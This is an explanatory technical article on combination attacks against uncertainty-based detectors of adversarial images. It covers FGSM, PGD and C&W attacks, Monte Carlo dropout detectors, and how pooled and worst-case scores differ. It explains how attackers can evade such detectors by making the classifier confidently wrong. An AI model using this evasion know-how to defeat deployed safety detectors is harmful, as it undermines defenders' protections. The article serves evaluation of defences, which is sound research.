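# Combination attacks on uncertainty-based detectors of adversarial examples

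## What a combination attack is, and how an uncertainty-based detector works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The input is usually a photograph. A few faint changes to its pixels, often too small for a person to see, can make an image classifier that had recognised a cat report a dog instead. An uncertainty-based detector measures how uncertain the model is about each input and flags the input as adversarial when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

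A combination attack uses several adversarial techniques against a detector of this kind. In the research literature the phrase covers four different things:

- A pooled attack is a test set that mixes adversarial examples from several attacks, with one detection score for the whole mixture.
- A worst-case attack, or multi-armed attack, makes several adversarial versions of the same input, and the detector succeeds only if it catches every version that fools the classifier.
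- A joint-objective attack is a single optimisation that seeks a wrong label and a low detector score at the same time.
- A sequential attack runs several attacks in order, each starting from the output of the one before.

A detection rate for one kind of combination attack can't be used as the rate for another. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the images from each of three attacks. Its pooled detection rate is 90%, but its worst-case rate can range from 90%, if it misses the same images in every attack, down to 70%, if it misses different images in each. Neither rate predicts how the detector will perform against joint-objective and sequential attacks, which optimise against the detector itself.

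The published names don't help much in telling these attacks apart. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis, 2019) uses "combination attack" for a pool of seven attack settings, and tests a joint-objective attack under the name "adaptive attack". The worst-case version comes from *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), which calls it "multi-armed". *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) calls a sequential attack a "combined attack".

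### Adversarial examples and the attacks that make them

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change the input, because swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog would prove nothing. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and its size is measured with a norm. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists the common norms: $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Feng and colleagues use the customary $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

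Changes this small can matter because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. No input changes by more than ε, but the total change grows with n. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so with weights averaging 0.1 in size, a shift of 0.03 in each number moves the total by about 9. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, mention later counterexamples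 to this explanation, but the attack derived from it still works.

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In the formula, x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's weights, and J the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so each pixel moves by the full ε. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, and its average confidence in those answers was 97.6%.

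Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead of one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as its one-step case. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where L is the loss, α is the step size and S is the set of changes that the budget allows. The projection Π acts whenever a step leaves the budget, and moves the image back to the nearest point inside it. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same loop. As Granese and colleagues describe the difference, BIM starts from the original image and PGD starts from the original plus random noise. The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds a running total of past gradients, so that one misleading gradient does less to throw the search off course.

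Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find points with much higher loss. This conjecture covers only the classification loss. An attacker who also faces a detector has to control the quantity the detector measures as well, so PGD on the loss alone may not be the strongest attack against the classifier and detector together.

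The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) turns the problem around. It has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Z is the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities, and t is the attacker's chosen wrong label. The second term falls until the raw output for t exceeds that of every other label by κ, and then stays constant. A binary search sets c, which balances keeping the change small against getting the wrong label. When κ is zero, the image only just crosses into the wrong class. A larger κ pushes it further in but requires a larger change. The choice of κ also affects uncertainty considerably.

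### How much the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is in place. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector, including its parameters, and can attack the classifier and detector together. A limited-knowledge attacker knows which kind of detector the defenders chose and how they trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, creates adversarial examples that fool it, and relies on them to fool the real system too. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, a property called transferability.

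An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Joint-objective and sequential attacks are adaptive, since the attacker must be able to compute or at least imitate the detector's score. Pooled and worst-case attacks need only the classifier and a stock of standard methods. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) stresses that adaptive attacks require a lot of information about the defence, while simultaneous attacks on one input require much less and still badly degrade leading detectors. However, the worst-case score somewhat overstates the success of an attacker who cannot query the detector, because that attacker does not know which version of the image will pass and would have to submit them all.

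Carlini and Wagner use the three levels to order their tests. A detector that misses zero-knowledge attacks has already failed, because a better-informed attacker can always run the same attack.

### From random passes to an uncertainty score

Defenders cannot rely on the confidence that an ordinary classifier reports. In the FGSM result on MNIST, the network was wrong with 97.6% confidence. Uncertainty-based detectors instead check whether the prediction stays stable when the network itself varies at random.

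The theory behind uncertainty-based detectors comes from Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each one, so its predictions come with an uncertainty estimate. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) describes how the modeller starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses the training data to update it to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Networks drawn from the posterior agree on inputs where the training data determine the prediction, and can disagree on others.

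Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampling method specialists treat as the gold standard, is in practice limited to models with a few hundred thousand parameters, according to Feng and colleagues. Most detectors use Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes much less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which helps prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also switches off random units when the network makes predictions, and treats each run as a draw from an approximate posterior. It is popular largely because it works with any network trained with dropout, without changing the architecture.

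The detector then works in three steps:

1. It runs the input through the network R times with fresh random draws. Pass r produces a vector of class probabilities, $y^{(r)}$.
2. It averages the R vectors into a mean prediction $\bar y$ and computes an uncertainty score.
3. It compares the score with a threshold τ and flags the input if the score is higher.

Such a detector is a stochastic defence: it draws random numbers at prediction time, so it can give the same image a slightly different score each time. Carlini and Wagner found that the number of passes makes little difference once it exceeds 20.

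The variance score measures how far the passes scatter around their mean:

$$U = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big\|y^{(r)}-\bar y\big\|^2$$

Some papers divide this by the number of classes, which rescales the threshold and changes nothing else. Predictive entropy looks only at the mean prediction and is high when the mean spreads its probability over several classes:

$$H(\bar y) = -\sum_k \bar y_k \log \bar y_k$$

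Mutual information subtracts from it the average entropy of the individual passes:

$$I = H(\bar y) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} H\big(y^{(r)}\big)$$

The subtraction separates two sources of uncertainty. A smudged digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, and any good network should split its probability between the two labels. Entropy is then high, but mutual information is low because the passes agree on the split. Feng and colleagues write total uncertainty (the entropy of the mean) as the sum of expected data uncertainty (the average entropy of the passes) and model uncertainty (the mutual information). A detector should respond to model uncertainty, because a picture can be ambiguous without being an attack.

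The table illustrates the scores for a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, and three random passes for each picture. The probabilities are for the class that the classifier reports, except in the last row, where they apply to either class. The entropies use natural logarithms.

| Picture | Probability in the three passes | Variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
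| Clean | 0.94, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.00013 | 0.20 | 0.0007 |
| Adversarial | 0.90, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.053 | 0.61 | 0.068 |
| Clean but ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

For the clean picture, the mean is 0.95 and the deviations are −0.01, 0.01 and 0. Their squares average 0.000067. The other class has the mirror-image probabilities and adds the same amount, for a total of 0.00013. For the adversarial picture, the mean is 0.70, the deviations are 0.20, −0.20 and 0, and the total for the two classes is 0.053. Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02 for a variance detector on MNIST. With that threshold, the detector passes the clean picture and flags the adversarial one. An entropy detector does worse on these three pictures, because any threshold low enough to catch the adversarial picture, at 0.61, also falsely flags the ambiguous one, at 0.69.

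Variance and mutual information rank the pictures alike, and Smith and Gal (2018) explain why in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. Replacing the logarithms in the mutual information formula with the first term of their Taylor series gives the variance, up to a constant factor. This may explain why the variance score, which began as an ad hoc choice, performed reasonably well. The approximation is loose for confident predictions, as the first row of the table shows. A fourth score, the variation ratio, is the share of passes that predict a class other than the most common one.

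### Why an adversarial input should score high, and why it might not

A geometric intuition motivates these detectors. Natural images, including the training data, occupy only a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel grids. An adversarial change does not correspond to any meaningful change in the scene, so it should push the image off the manifold, where the training data did little to constrain the weights and networks drawn from the posterior extrapolate differently.

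Early experiments seemed to support this. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained four kinds of Bayesian neural network on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM. The attacks lowered accuracy quickly, but entropy, variation ratio and mutual information all rose on the altered digits. They rose similarly when the researchers added Gaussian noise, which suggests that the networks treated both kinds of image as far from the training data. The evidence is thin because FGSM is a weak attack and MNIST is an easy dataset. Carlini and Wagner warn against relying on either alone.

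The approximation itself is also a reason for doubt, because it leads Monte Carlo dropout to underestimate uncertainty, sometimes severely. Li and Gal explain that the standard way of fitting an approximate posterior penalises it for putting probability where the true posterior has none, but not for leaving out places where the true posterior has some. The fit therefore tends to settle on one cluster of plausible weights and miss the others, and networks drawn from one cluster agree with each other more than they should.

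Smith and Gal compressed MNIST to a two-dimensional map, turned points on the map back into images, and measured a dropout network's uncertainty on each one. The scores looked reasonable close to the real digits, but further out the map had holes where the images were nonsense and the network still classified them confidently. A small ensemble of dropout networks, each trained from a different starting point, removed some of the holes. Even rare holes are a problem for a defender, because an attacker needs only one within the allowed perturbation. Smith and Gal also reported that mutual information could detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs, but this result did not hold after Feng and colleagues corrected errors in the code.

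### The dropout detector

Most later work uses the detector built by Feinman and colleagues as its reference point. Their networks use a dropout rate of 0.5 in the later layers. The detector makes 50 passes per image, computes the variance of each class probability, and averages over the classes. A second signal, a density estimate, measures how close the image lies to training images of the predicted class, using the activations of the last hidden layer instead of raw pixels. Each signal can catch images that the other misses. For example, density can miss an adversarial image that lies very near the wrong class's training data, but uncertainty may still catch it. The researchers combined the two signals with a logistic regression trained on examples of the attacks in question. The uncertainty signal alone needs only a threshold.

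They tested whether uncertainty rises under attack by comparing each adversarial image with its original. Besides FGSM and C&W, they used JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, and two versions of BIM. One version stops as soon as the classifier errs, and the other runs for a fixed number of steps, well past that point.

| Attack | MNIST: share with higher uncertainty than the original | CIFAR-10: share with higher uncertainty than the original |
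|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, run well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| C&W | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Most of the table supports the intuition, but the third row contradicts it. When BIM kept running on CIFAR-10, 96% of the adversarial images ended up no more uncertain than the clean images they came from, even though BIM had no information about the detector. A detector based on uncertainty alone would have been close to useless against them. The density signal still helped in this case, falling below its original value for 98.8% of the same images. Carlini and Wagner broke the dropout detector later the same year with an attack adapted to its randomness.

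### The minimum-uncertainty detector

Uniform dropout switches off every unit in a layer with the same probability. Sheikholeslami and colleagues choose the probabilities separately for each image and each layer, to make the image's uncertainty as low as possible. They reason that lower scores for clean images mean fewer false alarms at a given threshold. Clean images can't be identified in advance, so the detector minimises the score of every image it receives. They assume that an adversarial image puts the network in an unstable state, where a careful choice of units lowers the uncertainty less. They support this assumption with experiments but have no proof of it.

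In its basic form the detector first runs the image through the full network, with nothing switched off, and records the output $x_i$ of every hidden unit. It then picks a probability $p_i$ for each unit. On each of 20 random passes it makes C draws from the layer, with replacement, and keeps the units that come up at least once. It also rescales the units it keeps, so that the average signal stays the same. Unit i therefore survives a pass with probability $\pi_i = 1-(1-p_i)^C$. Up to a constant, the following sum is an upper bound on the variance that the switching adds in that layer:

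$$\sum_i x_i^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right)$$

The detector chooses the $p_i$ that make this sum smallest. Suppose a layer has two units, with outputs 3 and 1, and each pass makes a single draw. If both units have probability 0.5, the sum is 9 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 10. If the probabilities are proportional to the outputs, at 0.75 and 0.25, the sum is 9 × 1/3 + 1 × 3 = 6. Losing a unit with a large output causes more disturbance, so the detector keeps such units more often. When C is small, the best probabilities are proportional to the size of the outputs. Stochastic activation pruning, an earlier defence, used this rule as a heuristic, and the derivation justifies it. After the passes, the detector computes their mutual information and compares it with the threshold.

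With too few draws, the network loses so much information that even clean images look uncertain. If there are very many, nearly every unit survives and all the passes give the same answer, which leaves no spread to measure. The extra run through the full network also takes time. Sheikholeslami and colleagues offer a faster variant that sets the probabilities during each pass, though the slower version often did better in their tests.

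### What the attacker has to achieve

In the worked example, the classifier calls the adversarial picture of a cat a dog, with probabilities 0.90, 0.50 and 0.70 on the three passes. The attacker got the wrong label, but the detector flagged the picture because the passes disagreed. If the attacker finds a different change, still within the budget, for which the passes give "dog" 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95, the variance is 0.00013, the same as the clean picture's score. All the scores depend only on how the probabilities are spread, not on which class the passes favour. To beat the detector, the attacker therefore needs a wrong label on which all the passes agree.

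An attack can largely achieve this by making the network confident in the wrong label. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so a confident mean prediction keeps both low. With two classes, if the passes give "dog" an average probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.056 and the mutual information can be no larger. The variance is at most 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0198, which is just under the threshold of 0.02, however much the individual passes differ. Standard attacks already produce confident predictions, because they work by raising the probability of a wrong class. This would explain the BIM results on CIFAR-10. Small random changes to the network can change the predicted label of an image at the boundary between two classes, but not of one that the attack has pushed well past it.

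Moving an input deep into the wrong class takes a larger change, which may exceed the attacker's budget. The attacker also cannot know which units the detector will switch off on a given pass, so the change has to work for nearly any random draw. Attackers usually address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging over many draws while computing the attack. Pooled and worst-case attacks rely on one of several standard methods happening to reach a point where the passes agree, while joint-objective and sequential attacks aim for such a point directly.

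### How researchers score a detector

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes.

The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes it as one number: the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. Below 50%, the adversarial inputs tend to get lower uncertainty scores than the clean ones. For example, if three clean images score 0.001, 0.003 and 0.03, and three adversarial ones score 0.002, 0.05 and 0.06, the adversarial image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 78%. At a threshold of 0.02, the true positive rate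 is two in three and the false positive rate is one in three.

AUC figures are comparable only if the researchers chose their clean and adversarial images in the same way, and often they did not. Feinman and colleagues included noisy images in the clean group, as did Smith and Gal, so their detectors had to separate adversarial images from both noisy and untouched ones. Sheikholeslami and colleagues count only images that the full network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Smith and Gal report figures both with and without the attacks that failed to change the label.

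A detector can also have a high AUC and still be unusable. If 10% of clean images score higher than every adversarial image and the other 90% score lower than all of them, the AUC is 90%. But an operator who tolerates false alarms on only 1% of clean images has to set the threshold above every adversarial score, so the detector catches no adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

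## Testing a detector on many attacks at once: pooled and worst-case scores

A detector that does well against one attack may do badly against another, and a defender seldom knows which attack is coming. Pooled and worst-case tests therefore both use many attacks. Sheikholeslami and colleagues ran a pooled test, while Granese and colleagues ran a worst-case test. A detector with an otherwise respectable score can score close to chance in a worst-case test.

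### The seven-attack pool

The "combination attack" of Sheikholeslami and colleagues pools images from seven attack settings. FGSM, BIM and MIM are each run with $L_\infty$ budgets of 10/255 and 20/255, and C&W is the seventh setting. BIM and MIM take 20 steps of 1/255. C&W runs for at most 20 iterations at each of ten values of c, which is short for that attack. Each adversarial image is made by applying a single attack to a clean photograph, so the attacks are not chained. All seven are designed only to cause a wrong label, not to lower the uncertainty score.

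Their first classifier was ResNet20, a 20-layer network that labels 91.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They compared the minimum-uncertainty detector with stochastic activation pruning (SAP) and uniform dropout, which choose the units to switch off in other ways. Each detector has two settings, which control where in the network units are switched off and how many stay on. The researchers tuned these settings separately for each single attack, but used one fixed configuration per detector for the pool of all seven attacks.

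| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Classifier accuracy under attack | AUC, minimum uncertainty | AUC, SAP | AUC, uniform dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10/255 | 64.9% | 81.9 | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| FGSM, 20/255 | 56.9% | 88.7 | 85.3 | 81.0 |
| BIM, 10/255 | 5.2% | 67.0 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| BIM, 20/255 | 5.0% | 65.6 | 69.3 | 68.0 |
| MIM, 10/255 | 5.4% | 74.4 | 73.8 | 69.6 |
| MIM, 20/255 | 5.1% | 81.0 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
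| C&W | 11.7% | 81.6 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| All seven pooled | | 76.0 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

The minimum-uncertainty detector has the best pooled score, beating even two approximations of it that need less compute, which scored 72.8 and 72.9. But against BIM it is the worst of the three detectors in the table, behind even uniform dropout. BIM is also the attack that left 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images no more uncertain than their originals when Feinman and colleagues ran it for extra iterations. Someone who chose a detector by its pooled score would therefore pick the one weakest against BIM, an attack that can be used without any knowledge of the detector.

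### Why a pooled AUC is an average

The AUC counts correctly ordered pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, and in a pooled test the adversarial image in each pair comes from exactly one attack. Suppose attack k supplies $n_k$ of the n adversarial images, and the test has m clean images. Attack k then accounts for $n_k m$ pairs, and the detector orders a share $\mathrm{AUC}_k$ of them correctly. Adding up the correct pairs and dividing by the total, nm, gives

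$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pool}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\mathrm{AUC}_k$$

The pooled AUC is the average of the single-attack AUCs, weighted by each attack's share of the pool. In the earlier example with an AUC of 78%, the clean images scored 0.001, 0.003 and 0.03. Suppose attack A produced the adversarial image that scored 0.002, and attack B produced the two that scored 0.05 and 0.06. Attack A's image scored higher than one of the three clean images, so the AUC for attack A is 33%. Both of attack B's images scored higher than all three, so the AUC for attack B is 100%. One third of 33% plus two thirds of 100% gives the same 78%.

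A detector's pooled AUC is an average of its AUCs against the individual attacks, so it is at least as high as the lowest of them, and usually higher. The same holds for the true positive rate at a fixed threshold. Both results assume that the detector's settings stay the same and that every attack's adversarial examples are compared with the same clean images.

The CIFAR-10 figures allow a rough check. The pool contains only images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, so each attack's share of the pool should be roughly proportional to the drop in accuracy it caused. That drop is 26.6 percentage points for the weaker FGSM setting, 34.6 for the stronger one, 79.8 for C&W, and a little over 86 for each BIM and MIM setting. Weighted by these drops, the minimum-uncertainty detector's seven AUCs average 75.3, close to the pooled 76.0, while their unweighted average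 is 77.2.

The check is approximate because the researchers tuned the detector separately for each attack. The weights are also approximate, because the accuracies are for the classifier with its random switching turned on, while the researchers selected the test images using the full network's predictions.

Tuning made more difference to the other two detectors. The same calculation gives 75.6 for SAP and 73.3 for uniform dropout, each about 1.5 points above the detector's pooled score. With separate tuning for every attack, SAP would score slightly higher than the minimum-uncertainty detector. It scores lower on the pool because its best settings vary more from attack to attack. The minimum-uncertainty detector used the same settings for the pool as for five of the seven single attacks. This is an advantage that the single-attack scores don't show, since a defender has to fix the settings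 before an attack comes.

The effect of tuning is clearer in the second experiment, which used larger photographs of cats and dogs and a ResNet34 classifier with 94.5% accuracy on clean images. The pooled AUCs were 70.4 for the minimum-uncertainty detector, 67.1 for SAP and 66.1 for uniform dropout. Against single attacks, the minimum-uncertainty detector scored between 70.7 and 84.0, so its pooled score is slightly below its lowest single score, which could not happen if its settings were fixed. The researchers used different settings for the single-attack tests on BIM and C&W than for the pool, and the detector evidently did worse against those attacks with the pool's settings. If most of the shortfall comes from BIM, which makes up nearly 40% of the pool by the same estimate, the AUC against BIM with those settings was only about 62 to 64.

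A pooled score also depends on the mix of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the four BIM and MIM settings supply about 71% of the adversarial images and the two FGSM settings about 13%. Leaving out BIM would raise the minimum-uncertainty detector's average from 75.3 to about 80. Two pooled scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same attacks in the same proportions.

### One miss counts as a failure

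An attacker has no reason to use a representative mixture of attacks, since one image that gets past the detector is enough. MEAD, the test that Granese and colleagues designed, builds this into the score:

1. The tester attacks a clean image with every method in a group. All the attacks in a group have the same norm and the same perturbation budget.
2. The tester discards the versions that do not fool the classifier.
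3. The detector examines the remaining versions. If it flags all of them, the image counts as a true positive. If it misses even one, the image counts as a false negative.
4. The detector also examines the clean images, one at a time, and any that it flags count as false positives.

An image is a true positive in this test exactly when its lowest-scoring successful version scores above the threshold. The worst-case AUC is therefore the probability that the lowest-scoring successful version of an attacked image scores higher than a random clean image. The pooled AUC can't be lower than the lowest single-attack AUC, whereas the worst-case AUC can't be higher than it if every attack succeeds on every image.

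Granese and colleagues did not test the minimum-uncertainty detector, but its CIFAR-10 results give an idea of how much pooled and worst-case scores can differ. Its lowest AUC was 65.6, against BIM at the larger budget, which succeeded on about 95% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Even if the detector ranked all the other attacked images perfectly, its worst-case AUC over the seven attacks would be at most about 68, compared with 76.0 for the pool.

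### Four loss functions

Much of the variety in MEAD comes from changing the loss that the attack maximises. PGD, BIM and FGSM usually maximise cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, but Granese and colleagues also ran each of them with three other losses. In the formulas below, $q_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives class k for the clean image, $q'_k$ is the probability for the altered image, and y is the true label.

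- Cross-entropy: $-\log q'_y$
- Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another: $\sum_k q_k \log (q_k/q'_k)$
- Fisher-Rao distance, a geometric distance between the two predictions: $2\arccos \sum_k \sqrt{q_k q'_k}$
- Gini impurity, which depends only on how evenly the new prediction spreads its probability: $1-\sqrt{\sum_k q_k'^2}$

The table gives the four losses for a picture of a cat that the classifier at first labels "cat" with probability 0.95.

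| Loss | Unaltered (cat 0.95, dog 0.05) | Undecided (0.50, 0.50) | Confidently wrong (cat 0.10, dog 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0 | 0.49 | 1.99 |
| Fisher-Rao | 0 | 1.12 | 2.05 |
| Gini impurity | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The first three losses keep rising as the classifier becomes more confident that the cat is a dog. The Gini loss peaks when the classifier is least certain and then falls, so an attack that maximises it stops near the boundary between the classes. This produces a different kind of adversarial image, which may only just have the wrong label.

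Granese and colleagues showed the difference with an artificial dataset of 600 points in a plane, drawn from two overlapping clouds. The cross-entropy attack moved points into the other cloud, and the Gini attack moved them to the border between the clouds. A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on those attacks and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. A detector trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on those attacks and 63% accurate on cross-entropy attacks. A detector trained on both was 79.8% accurate on Gini attacks and 66.3% accurate on cross-entropy attacks.

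The losses that were hardest to detect also differed between the real detectors. With PGD on CIFAR-10 and an $L_1$ budget of 40 (the changes to all the pixels add up to at most 40), a detector called feature squeezing had an AUC of 71.4 against Gini and 99.0 against each of the other three losses. Another, based on local intrinsic dimensionality, did best against Gini, at 93.3, and scored between 83.8 and 85.0 against the others. In this setting, cross-entropy fooled the classifier on 95% of images, Gini on 70%, Kullback-Leibler on 62% and Fisher-Rao on 54%. A loss that fools the classifier less often can still make a worst-case test harder, because some of its successes evade the detector on images where the versions made with other losses would be caught.

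### How five detectors fared

Only one of the five detectors in MEAD measures uncertainty in the Bayesian sense. It is the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues, which Granese and colleagues call KD-BU, for kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty. The other four work as follows:

- NSS, short for natural scene statistics, checks whether the pixels have the statistical regularities of ordinary photographs.
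- LID, the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many dimensions the data fill around the input in the network's hidden layers.
- Feature squeezing simplifies the image and measures how much the prediction changes.
- MagNet compresses and reconstructs the image with networks trained on clean data, and looks for large errors or a changed prediction.

KD-BU, NSS and LID need adversarial examples for training. Granese and colleagues trained them only on PGD images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03125, almost exactly the usual 8/255. Feature squeezing and MagNet need only clean images for training.

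The table gives the AUCs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier. The $L_1$ columns provide the cleanest comparison, because every attack there is PGD and only the loss differs. The last two columns average over all the groups. The final one is the share of clean images that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the attacked images.

| Detector | $L_1$, one loss at a time | $L_1$, worst case over four losses | Overall worst-case AUC | False positives at 95% detection |
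|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD-BU | 69.8 to 74.3 | 50.9 | 53.0 | 95.2% |
| NSS | 67.1 to 67.8 | 62.9 | 71.8 | 66.1% |
| LID | 69.1 to 88.9 | 50.8 | 64.0 | 81.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 73.5 to 92.9 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 73.6% |
| MagNet | 49.1 to 50.1 | 49.6 | 64.6 | 69.7% |

KD-BU has the lowest overall score. Against any one loss in the $L_1$ group, its AUC is about 70 to 74, which is mediocre but well above chance. When it has to catch all the successful versions, its AUC drops to 50.9. To catch 95% of attacked images overall, it must flag 95.2% of clean ones. KD-BU also ranked last on MNIST, where it scored 51.5 overall and the other detectors scored between 72.8 and 93.4.

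Perhaps the most informative comparison is at the customary budget of about 8/255. PGD, BIM and FGSM, each with four losses, make twelve versions of every image, and about eight of them fool the classifier. The worst-case AUC is 83.0 for NSS, 59.6 for feature squeezing, 58.6 for MagNet, 41.4 for LID and 29.2 for KD-BU. KD-BU was trained on PGD attacks with the same norm and budget, so unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain its low score.

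These figures are for KD-BU, which combines density and uncertainty and was trained on a single attack. They don't show how well uncertainty would work alone, or how KD-BU would do after training on several attacks. Granese and colleagues did not retrain the detectors for each attack, and they acknowledge that this is why those that need adversarial training examples do much worse in their test than in the original papers, even with one loss at a time. Only the further drop from a single loss to the worst case comes from the stricter count.

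### What counts as chance, and why some single scores are lower

Granese and colleagues describe KD-BU as worse than a random detector in most settings. That is true if a random detector has an AUC of 50%, but under MEAD's rule its AUC can be much lower. Suppose a detector gives every image a random score, and an attacked image has K successful versions. The attacked image counts as detected only if the lowest of its K scores is above the threshold, while a clean image has one score. The lowest of K random scores exceeds one other random score with probability 1/(K+1), so the AUC is 50% for one version, 20% for four and 10% for nine.

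In the $L_\infty$ groups on CIFAR-10, between eight and ten attacked versions of each image succeed on average. KD-BU's average AUC in these groups is 36.8%, which is below 50% but well above the about 10% that independent random scores would give, so the detector picks up some information about the attacks. It is still useless in practice, because it would have to flag 96.9% of clean images to catch 95% of the attacked ones.

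In the table of five detectors, feature squeezing scored 73.5 against the Gini loss alone in the $L_1$ group, but 75.4 in the worst case over all four losses. The worst-case score can be higher, even though it includes the Gini loss, because the second step of the procedure discards unsuccessful versions, so the two scores cover different sets of images.

Suppose a tester attacks ten images with two losses. The first loss fools the classifier on only five images, and the detector catches three of those five, or 60%. The second fools the classifier on all ten, and the detector misses only one, which it also missed with the first loss. In the worst-case count, the detector misses two of the ten images and catches 80%. The five images on which the first loss failed are left out of that loss's own score, but they count as detections in the worst case because the detector caught the versions made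 with the second loss.

In the $L_\infty$ groups, the score for a single loss already covers at least three methods, PGD, BIM and FGSM, and the detector has to catch the successful versions from all of them. Granese and colleagues' term "single-armed" means one loss, but not always one attack. KD-BU's $L_\infty$ averages of 53.7 to 68.1 for single losses are therefore partly worst-case scores.

### How far apart the two scores can be

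Suppose seven attacks always fool the classifier, and a detector catches 90% of the adversarial images from each attack. Its pooled score is 90%. The worst-case score counts an image as caught only if the detector catches all seven versions of it. If the detector's misses are independent across attacks, the chance of this is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

Independence is only one possibility. The rate is higher if the misses fall on the same images and lower if they fall on different ones, and the range widens with the number of attacks:

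| Number of attacks, each caught 90% of the time | Pooled rate | Worst case, same images missed | Worst case, independent misses | Worst case, misses spread as widely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 73% | 70% |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 13 | 90% | 90% | 25% | 0% |

If a detector's misses were independent across seven attacks, it would have to catch 98.5% of images under each attack to catch 90% in the worst case.

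MagNet's results on CIFAR-10 illustrate the gap between pooled and worst-case scores. With twelve adversarial versions of each image, its worst-case AUC was 97.0 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25 and 98.0 at 0.5. At a budget of 0.3125, Granese and colleagues added a C&W attack as a thirteenth version, and the AUC fell to 52.6. C&W fooled the classifier on nearly every image, and MagNet could hardly tell the resulting images from clean ones. In a pool, C&W would have supplied only about a tenth of the adversarial images. If MagNet ranked the rest as well as it did at the neighbouring budgets, its pooled AUC would have been about 93, despite its almost complete failure to detect C&W.

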